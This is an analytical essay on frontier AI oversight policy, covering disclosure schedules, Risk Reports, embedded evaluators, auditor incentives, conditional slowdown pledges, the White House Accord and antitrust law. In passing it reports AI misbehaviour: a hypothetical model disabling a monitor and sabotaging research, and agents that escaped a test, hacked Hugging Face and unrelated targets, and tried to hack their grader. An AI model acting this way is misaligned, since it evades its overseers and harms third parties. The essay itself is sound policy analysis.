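Suppose Alder, the invented lab, finishes training a model on 20 January. Its staff start using it on 9 February, and Alder releases it on 15 June. Under the quarterly rule, Alder reports 30 days after each quarter ends and must include any unreleased model that is clearly stronger than its public ones and has been in use for a month.

| Date | What happens | What the public learns under a release rule | What the public learns under a quarterly rule |
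|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Training ends | Nothing | Nothing |
| 9 February | Staff start using the model | Nothing | Nothing |
| 30 April | Report on January to March is due | Nothing | The model exists, what it can do and how staff use it |
| May | Staff catch the model switching off a monitor | Nothing | Nothing |
| 15 June | Alder releases the model | Test results and known risks | Only what Alder volunteers |
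| 30 July | Report on April to June is due | Nothing new | What happened in May, and a fuller assessment |

The public hears about the model 46 days sooner under the quarterly rule than under the release rule. But if staff had started using it on 9 March, it would have missed the first report, and the public would have heard about it 45 days later than under the release rule. Greenblatt's waiting period could have the same effect, because if Alder may leave an unreleased model out of its reports for three months, the April report needn't mention this one.

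If a lab releases a model within a few weeks, a quarterly rule can easily lead to later disclosure than a rule tied to release. Delaney and colleagues write that the period of purely internal use has shortened since GPT-4, which weakens Greenblatt's argument for set intervals as applied to ordinary launches. His argument is much stronger for models that a company keeps internal for six months or never releases.

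### What a release date is good for

Requiring a report before each release gives lawmakers leverage. Suppose Alder's new model will earn $20 million a day. If Alder can't launch without a report, finishing the report a week late costs it $140 million. If it misses a quarterly deadline in California, it risks a fine of at most $1 million. But the threat of losing $140 million would also make staff rush the report, and lawmakers can't easily prevent that without giving up the leverage.

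One option is to set deadlines that don't depend on any particular launch but still penalize lateness. Kwon and Casper mention fines scaled to a company's revenue, and restrictions on public releases until a company shows it is following the rules for internal use. Under such a restriction, Alder would have to finish an overdue quarterly report before launching anything, though in most quarters it would finish the report long before a launch.

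Scheduled deadlines cause rushing too, the reason Anthropic gave for testing its models every six months instead of every three. In July 2026 it tried another remedy, letting each Risk Report describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Staff no longer have to add last-minute changes to the report, but readers get older information.

A report can also come too late to prevent harm. If Alder's model sabotages research in February, a report in April won't undo the damage, and neither will the release rule's report in June. The release rule works better for dangers to the public, because a customer or journalist can read about a weak filter on the day the product appears. If the report came a month after release, millions of people might use the model first.

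Checks before release may also give a company a reason not to release. A reader who replied to Greenblatt feared that such checks would encourage a lab to keep its best model to itself and speed up its own research in secret. Labs may be tempted to do this even without the checks because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, releasing a model that accelerates AI research would help their competitors. A quarterly rule that covers unreleased models removes one advantage of secrecy, since the company has to report whether or not it releases the model. Of all the effects of changing the date, this is the most likely to change a company's incentives.

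### Is progress slow enough?

Greenblatt's plan uses a report on one model as evidence about the next. This is reasonable only if AI improves slowly and steadily and safeguards are stronger than the current model requires. He wants safeguards to be good enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally the next six.

Call the time between reports *T*, the delay before publication *L*, and the pace of progress *g*, where 1 is normal. The margin, measured in months of normal progress, has to be at least

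*g* × (*T* + *L*).

Quarterly reports with a one-month delay need a margin of four months at the normal pace of progress and eight months if the pace doubles. A six-month margin is enough up to one and a half times the normal pace. Reports every six months with the same delay need a seven-month margin even at the normal pace.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026). Faster research doesn't speed up progress by the same proportion, so quarterly reports may still have been frequent enough on average.

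But progress wasn't steady. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, described Claude Opus 4.6 as the company's most capable model. On the 24th of that month, staff began using the early version of Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz judges that the step between these two models was worth several release cycles. A jump that large could use up months of margin at once.

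There is also little sign that the labs had a safety margin. OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July. That prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that its models had had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and had hacked real websites in three incidents. It hadn't noticed until then. If safeguards fail with today's models, they are unlikely to be ready for the models of six months from now. Anthropic has also conceded that its most concrete tests no longer capture improvements in its models, which makes any remaining margin hard to measure.

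Greenblatt's condition therefore looks doubtful at the leading labs by late 2026. He had allowed for this, writing that companies should report more often if AI began to speed up its own development. Waiting for a release would lengthen the gap for models that stay inside the company.

### What the first reports contained

In its policy, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that judgement, which may be well after staff begin using the model.

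Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The next Risk Report came out four months later, so anyone relying only on scheduled reports would not have heard about the model until then.

The schedule worked much better with the model Anthropic calls Model 2, which a rule tied to releases would never have required the company to report on. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the model in August, said staff used it heavily for coding and producing data, and had no plans to release it. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

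The August report describes the company as of 15 July and was published on 14 August, the full 30 days later that the policy allows. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that another model, Opus 5, was released after the cut-off. Mowshowitz remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

He had been sceptical of these reports, but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot of alarming information that it could have withheld. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also corrected its February report, which had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic now says that a risk it had called very low was low. A company that has to report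 again in a few months has a regular opportunity to admit such mistakes.

The reasoning in the reports is less impressive. In February Anthropic rated the danger from automated research as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust didn't use its power to request an outside review of the August report.

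California also requires regular reports on internal use, but the public can't read them. Under the text quoted in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) says the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

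Kwon and Casper note that the law entitles even officials only to summaries, not to the underlying test results. The company also decides which changes to a model are important enough to disclose between reports. Kwon and Casper warn that quarterly reports may amount to "periodic snapshots of moving targets". For example, if engineers retrain a model slightly every day in February, it may be far more capable by March even though no single change seemed worth disclosing.

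So far, companies must produce confidential summaries, but the detailed public reports are voluntary. Lawmakers could require more of these public reports. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that companies disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who makes the decisions. Delaney and colleagues would give details of the defences against disloyal employees only to regulators, because such an employee could use the details to evade those defences.

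### Reporting on the company

A report due every quarter doesn't have to be about any particular model. Anthropic describes its February report as an assessment of the company's "activities as a whole", including the models it runs only internally.

This wider scope matters when the danger comes from how a company works. The contractors' chats ran without the usual filters, so the model could have passed its ordinary tests while the platform was unsafe. A rule about the company also avoids some arguments over what counts as a new model. Google could say that its updated Deep Think ran on a model it had already evaluated, but under a quarterly rule it would still have had to describe its work that quarter.

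Rules about models are easy to check. If a lab launches a model without a system card, outsiders can see that the same day. Omissions from a company-wide report are much harder for them to notice, and Anthropic itself missed the contractor platforms in February. Readers may also overlook a bad result in a long report, and the August one ran to 186 pages.

Another reader of Greenblatt's proposal suggested having auditors judge whether a company has sensible policies about what to test and when to disclose the results, and whether it follows them. Anthropic has already passed an audit of this general kind, against an international standard for management systems, though the reader thought it missed the most important dangers. Anthropic's safety policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review only checks whether the company followed its main procedures, so a lab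 could pass one while using a dangerous model.

SB 53 already mixes the two approaches. Whether its main duties apply depends partly on a company's revenue, but the public gets a report when a model is released. A legislature could keep a short report at release, so that customers know what they are using, and move the harder questions about internal use into a public report on the whole company.

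## Would outside inspectors change what companies do?

If an inspector working inside Anthropic had asked to see every place where people were using its models, they might have noticed the contractors' platforms that the company overlooked in its February report.

Inspectors can change a company's behaviour by making it more likely that outsiders find out about a broken promise, and by telling the company things it didn't know about its own models.

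Suppose, as in the earlier example, that pausing would cost Alder, the invented lab, $2 billion and being caught in a false denial would cost it $5 billion. Admitting the danger is then the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above 40 percent, so an inspector who raises that chance from 10 percent to 60 percent gives Alder a reason to pause. But if exposure would cost only $1 billion, Alder will carry on even if exposure is certain. Inspection alone can't make a promise worth keeping if being caught breaking it would cost the company less than keeping it.

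Outsiders can help a company by telling it about problems it has missed, even when no penalty follows. OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. In 2026, outside researchers tested OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents and found gaps in its coverage, and OpenAI widened it. A lab usually wants to fix a fault like that, but it has less reason to welcome an inspector whose findings might oblige it to pause.

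What inspectors find also depends on when they arrive. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss how staff use a model internally and how the company reacts to warning signs.

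### Four kinds of inspector

| | Hired auditor | Embedded evaluator | Industry standards body | Licensed private regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The lab | Varies; METR takes no fee from Anthropic | Probably the labs, through fees | The lab, which has to buy the service |
| Who chooses the inspector? | The lab | The lab | The body | The lab, from a list of licensed regulators |
| Who sets the standard? | Often the lab | Nobody yet | The body | The government sets the goal, the regulator the methods |
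| What access? | What the contract allows | Offices, staff and internal systems, within agreed limits | Models before release | What the regulator requires |
| What follows a bad finding? | A critical report or a lost certificate | A public report, possibly with omissions | Fines or expulsion, if it copies the finance industry | Penalties for the lab; a lenient regulator can lose its licence |

Accounting shows the problem with letting a company hire its own auditor. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen stood to lose a lot of money by objecting to the accounts.

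Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body for AI in July 2026. Rubio-Licht reports that Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Members' fees fund FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. It can fine a firm or expel it, and expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong. Unless a similar law required AI labs to belong to their industry body, a lab could leave.

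Elon Musk suggested that American labs and several leading Chinese ones test each other's models. Rivals have the expertise to find faults and a strong incentive to look hard for them, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate those faults and to learn about a competitor's product.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and require every lab to buy oversight from one of them. The government would withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients fell short of the government's goals. This could work well for frequent, measurable harms such as leaks of private data, but it would work badly for catastrophes, because the government might not learn that a regulator had been too lenient until one happened. Officials would therefore have to check the regulators' work directly.

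### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on outside inspections comes from India. The state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), reports a two-year test of a different arrangement on 473 factories.

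The researchers chose 233 of the factories at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then went back to some of the factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over a limit. In response, the factories cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation in emissions, and the dirtiest ones cut the most. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly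 under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives and not from selecting more honest auditors.

The payment system is the easiest part to copy. A levy of 0.1 percent on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would raise $17 million, or $68 million over a year. That would pay for 68 inspectors at $1 million each, whose salaries would not depend on Anthropic's goodwill. A second team could also repeat a sample of the first team's tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat.

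Other parts would be harder to copy. Gujarat had numerical pollution limits, and two people with the right equipment could measure the same chimney. No comparable instrument exists for measuring whether an AI model will turn against its developer. The state could also close factories, and those most at risk of severe penalties cut pollution the most. Randomly assigning inspectors is less useful when there are only a handful of labs and a few groups able to inspect them. The researchers also introduced several changes together, so their trial can't show whether the changes to payment and assignment would have achieved much without the repeat measurements.

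### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators were the one part of Amodei's September plan that Anthropic could adopt on its own. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can demand that METR remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data and details of how Anthropic builds its models, but METR may tell readers whether it considers a removal justified.

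The arrangement was less new than the announcement suggested. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff had begun an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

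METR published its results on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up in its research below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

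This small difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research used the figure two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not have learned this from the public report, so they needed someone who had seen the private one.

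Readers still can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers, which is a legitimate concern. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

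According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment raised concern outside the company about how close the labs are to AI that builds its own successors, and led to calls for regulation. Anthropic delayed its next-generation model later that month, but it has published nothing showing that METR's findings caused the delay.

### OpenAI's narrower version

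Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November that it would begin with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can examine some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

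A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a restriction quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

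An engineer might tell Apollo, for example, that colleagues switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the records. If it can't find the gap and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. That right is still valuable because it lets readers see that something is missing. OpenAI also can't make Apollo remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

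Goodfire will examine what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it will do less to expose a broken promise.

OpenAI told its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. It partly followed Anthropic, but gave less access than Altman had promised. Its motive is also unclear. OpenAI presented the programme as a way of meeting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's promise. The government's request may have influenced OpenAI as much as Anthropic's example did.

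Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also supported embedding evaluators in September. More than 100 researchers and others, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have the access of senior staff, speak directly to the company's board and publish their disagreements with each other. They wanted companies to have only a limited time to request removals, and only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy. They also wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the company, a condition Accenture would struggle to meet because it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic.

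GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that the work should be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. A four-month pilot falls short of that standard.

### Bank supervisors and their fines

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that banks listen because they could face huge fines. Anthropic, by contrast, invited METR and can ask it to leave.

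Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Someone who sits beside those employees, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earn the same as employees, and the money comes from the company's backers, they may hesitate to upset those backers. He thinks the result would probably be closer to Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, than to modern banking.

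The best reply is that others can impose the penalty, even if the inspector can't. California already prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, and securities law lets shareholders sue over misleading claims. Both laws are hard to enforce while only the company knows the truth. If an evaluator reports that Alder lied about a test, the attorney general knows what to ask for, and shareholders have grounds for a lawsuit. Amodei also wants governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, so he isn't relying on goodwill alone.

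This reply works when a company is dishonest, but not when it is open about doing something dangerous. If METR found that Alder had crossed a threshold, and Alder agreed and carried on, nobody could sue it for deception. Karpf is therefore right that inspectors need legal force to stop a company from doing something dangerous, although they can make it more truthful without that. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar point to Rubio-Licht, saying that for outside testing to change behaviour, there must be, among other things, a duty to fix the faults it finds.

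### What would an auditor check against?

Even a powerful and honest auditor achieves little if the standard is weak. Suppose Alder's framework promises to test whether each model would help someone make biological weapons, and Alder does this by asking the model twenty easy questions. Even a publicly paid auditor whom Alder had no part in choosing would have to report that Alder had kept its promise.

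Accounting deals with this by having an independent board write the rules, so a company can pressure its auditor, but the auditor can't offer it an easier rule. Enron shows that the rules also have to be good. It kept debts out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships, which the rules allowed if outsiders supplied at least 3 percent of a partnership's capital. Some of Enron's partnerships broke even that rule, and it was the auditor's job to catch them. Others could follow it and still mislead investors. The board tightened the rule in 2003.

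An AI standards board would have a harder job. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have inspectors investigate the important questions and publish as much evidence as they can. Other labs could then copy safeguards that work, independent scientists could help write the standards, and everyone could judge whether the inspectors were any good. Six weeks after Cotra made this argument, Anthropic removed material from METR's assessment, which shows how hard this openness is to achieve.

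Apollo is more optimistic about checking claims. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not tried to undermine safeguards during internal use. This claim is precise enough that one clear case would disprove it, though finding none would not prove it. Cotra's criticism applies much more to a claim that the overall risk is "low".

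The two approaches complement each other reasonably well. Evaluators can already check whether monitoring covers every training run or whether a company ran a promised test. On the larger question of whether a model is safe, they can mostly gather evidence that a future board could use.

### Employees who speak up

Some employee already knows much of what an inspector looks for. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees revealed 17 percent of them and auditors 10 percent. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41 percent.

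Protecting employees who speak up costs much less than putting inspectors in every lab. It also avoids the problem of access, since engineers can already read their own Slack messages. Without protection, employees can lose a lot of money by speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit documents to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it.

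California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report serious risks, but it doesn't pay them. American securities regulators pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. Even if California paid 30 percent of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, the informant would get $300,000, less than the entry-level salary Karpf mentions. An employee with valuable shares in the company would still lose money by speaking, so she would need another reason to do it, as Jacob Coxon evidently had.

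Employees can report only what they have noticed. Nobody at OpenAI could have reported the Hugging Face attack before the company knew about it, but an inspector searching the records might have found it. An employee may also see one alarming message without knowing whether it matters, and an inspector with access to the logs could find out. Lawmakers could make it easier for staff to raise such concerns by protecting what they tell an embedded evaluator as well as what they tell the attorney general.

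## Would companies slow down if all were asked together?

A lab that won't slow down alone may still be willing to promise that it will slow down if its rivals do. Such a promise seems easy to make, because the lab gives up nothing until the others move. It can also fail without anyone breaking it. If one lab, Alder, promises to slow down once another, Birch, has, and Birch promises to slow down once Alder has, both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises. Someone has to propose the same date and wording to both, and a request made to all the labs at once can include these.

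### What a conditional promise changes

In the race game, Alder and Birch earn 6 each if both are careful and 3 each if both are fast. If only one is careful, it earns 1 and its rival earns 9. Alder therefore has two reasons to go fast: to avoid earning 1 and to try to earn 9.

Suppose both labs promise to be careful for as long as the other is, and each can see immediately what the other is doing. If Birch speeds up, Alder does too, so Birch can't get 9 and Alder can't get stuck with 1. Each lab gets 6 if both are careful and 3 if both speed up, so both choose to be careful, without needing a fine or any goodwill.

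It usually takes time to notice a breach, though. The table spreads the same profits evenly over a year and assumes that Birch starts cheating on 1 January and Alder stays careful until it finds out.

| Months before Alder notices | Birch's profit | Alder's profit | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | No |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | It breaks even |
| 9 | 7.5 | 1.5 | Yes |

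In this case, the promise holds if Alder could tell within six months that Birch was breaking it. A lab that judged its rivals' pace by their launches could easily take that long. OpenAI's staff, for example, used GPT-4 for about six months before its release. If a few months' head start also gave Birch a lasting advantage, Alder would have to notice sooner. This is why Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace.

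If Alder and Birch have promised to slow down only when every lab does, a third lab, Cedar, can release them both from that promise by refusing to slow down. If they have promised to slow down when most labs do, Cedar can keep going and overtake them. They could safely ignore Cedar if it were three years behind, but not if it were three months behind.

The labs also have to agree on what counts as slowing down. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in an earlier period. A lab in that position could cut its pace by a quarter and truthfully announce a slowdown, while still improving its models one and a half times as fast as in the earlier period.

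### Conditional promises before the summer

Some companies had made statements of this kind before anything required them to. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought he would. No company can meet that condition by itself. A month later, Anthropic replaced its general pause pledge with narrower promises that also depend on what its rivals do.

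That summer the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised four labs for retreating from unilateral pledges. The complaint is fair, because a company that has promised to stop whatever its rivals do must explain itself if it carries on, whereas one that has promised to stop only if everyone does can point to any rival that hasn't stopped.

### The break-in and the September essay

Amodei later described how OpenAI's AI agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face in July. They attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed, and they tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every frontier company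 to act as if the incident had been its own.

It was one of two reasons he gave on 12 September for wanting the industry to slow down. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He added that the three steps of his plan, from embedded evaluators to agreements with authoritarian governments, didn't have to happen strictly in order.

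Amodei calls this "pacing", which means limiting how fast AI's abilities grow without stopping development. He thought a pause made little sense when campaigners asked for one in 2023, because models then couldn't deceive well enough for researchers to learn much about deception from studying them. Today's models can, so he expects an extra year or two to be much more useful now. In his November essay, he still called a halt infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

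His rivals answered within hours. According to Berkowitz, Musk wrote that "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, and early that afternoon Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

These replies help if Alder fears that Birch would race no matter what, because Alder hears Birch say in public that it would rather not. But the executives' short endorsements didn't set a pace or a starting date, and Berkowitz wondered whether the four labs even agreed on what "slow" meant. Each lab could keep waiting for the others without contradicting anything it had said.

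### The White House Accord

Seventeen days later the companies signed a common text. On 29 September President Trump met the industry's leaders and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the plan the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

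Six companies signed the accord, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign this one. The accord is one page long and describes four layers of control.

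| Layer | What a company should do | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, test their alignment and block cyberattacks | The company's staff |
| Internal risk review | Put a dedicated team in charge of the controls | That team |
| Outside audit | Have an external auditor verify that the controls work | An auditor the company appoints |
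| Board oversight | Form an independent committee to read the auditors' reports and oversee repairs | The company's directors |

Deutscher notes that the companies already followed several of these practices. Leading labs had controls against cyberattacks, for instance, though OpenAI's had failed in July. The board committee and the outside audit probably require new steps from some signatories, though Anthropic had already promised to admit evaluators.

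None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Huang's signature fits this reading, because Nvidia sells the chips that labs use to train models and would have had reason to hesitate over a pact that cut the amount of training.

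The Accord also does little to support a conditional promise. Birch's auditor reports to Birch's board, so Alder learns nothing from the audit about whether Birch is being careful, and has no better reason than before to be careful itself. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and those meetings could eventually produce a shared definition of a safe pace.

The Accord contains no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide how much oversight they get. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the arrangement needs binding enforcement or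 federal supervision. A state attorney general could still take action against a company that lied about passing an audit, but under state law rather than the Accord.

Londono takes a friendlier view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation. He calls the document a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions open. Among the signatories, Zuckerberg said it wasn't "the only thing that we will ever do", as The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports, and Amodei also called it a start. According to Basu, David Sacks treated the matter as settled and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The document's vague reference to future laws or regulations is consistent with either view.

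### What the companies did next

Basu reports that on the day of the signing, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. The company was putting off its share offering to work on safety, but it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay that price presumably expect rapid growth.

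| Company | What its leaders said in September | What it had changed by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Companies must slow the pace, and it would admit evaluators without waiting for others | Gave METR employee-like access; delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Agreed on pacing and promised evaluators the same kind of access | Admitted four outside groups on narrower terms; widened its internal monitoring |

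The public record for Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia is much thinner and consists mostly of statements their leaders have made or signed. The companies may have made changes privately, but a rival deciding whether to slow down can't respond to changes it doesn't know about.

Anthropic's delay is the clearest slowdown since the September declarations, and it wasn't conditional on what other companies did. Neither were the August pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Those pauses came close enough together that each company may have found it easier to stop because the other had, though the incidents at both labs are enough to explain them.

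The labs have been more willing to slow down briefly on their own than the first version of the game predicts, and slower to agree to anything that would bind them all. A leading lab loses relatively little by delaying a few weeks. The argument for a joint promise depends on longer delays, like the year or two Amodei has in mind, and no lab has offered to delay that long alone.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

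American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. If three bakeries agree to bake less bread, the price rises and customers lose. Customers of AI labs similarly get less for their money if three labs agree to release weaker models or to release them later. Courts condemn plain agreements to cut output without asking whether they did some good. Customers who sue successfully can collect three times their losses, and prosecutors can seek prison sentences for the executives.

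A concern for safety doesn't excuse such an agreement. In the 1970s an American engineers' society forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that Congress had already chosen competition and that an industry can't exempt itself by arguing that competition is unsafe.

Even announcing a conditional promise can be legally risky. In 2004 Valassis, one of two American companies that printed newspaper coupon inserts, told investors that it would stop competing for its rival's customers, but would start again unless the rival did the same. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled. A lawyer at an AI company would notice that "We will slow down if they do" has much the same structure, though its purpose is very different.

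| What the labs might do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Decide separately to delay a model | Low |
| Publish safety research for rivals to use | Low |
| Ask Congress together for a law that slows everyone | Low, because the law protects joint lobbying |
| Write common safety tests through an open standards body | Moderate; courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition |
| Agree among themselves how fast to improve models | High |

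Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News. Judging by the table, Altman is right about evaluators, monitoring and a company's own delays, while Amodei is right about a shared limit on speed, which is the only item that a conditional promise strictly requires.

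White House approval probably wouldn't protect such a limit from an antitrust challenge. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court ruled that informal encouragement from officials is no defence against a price-fixing charge.

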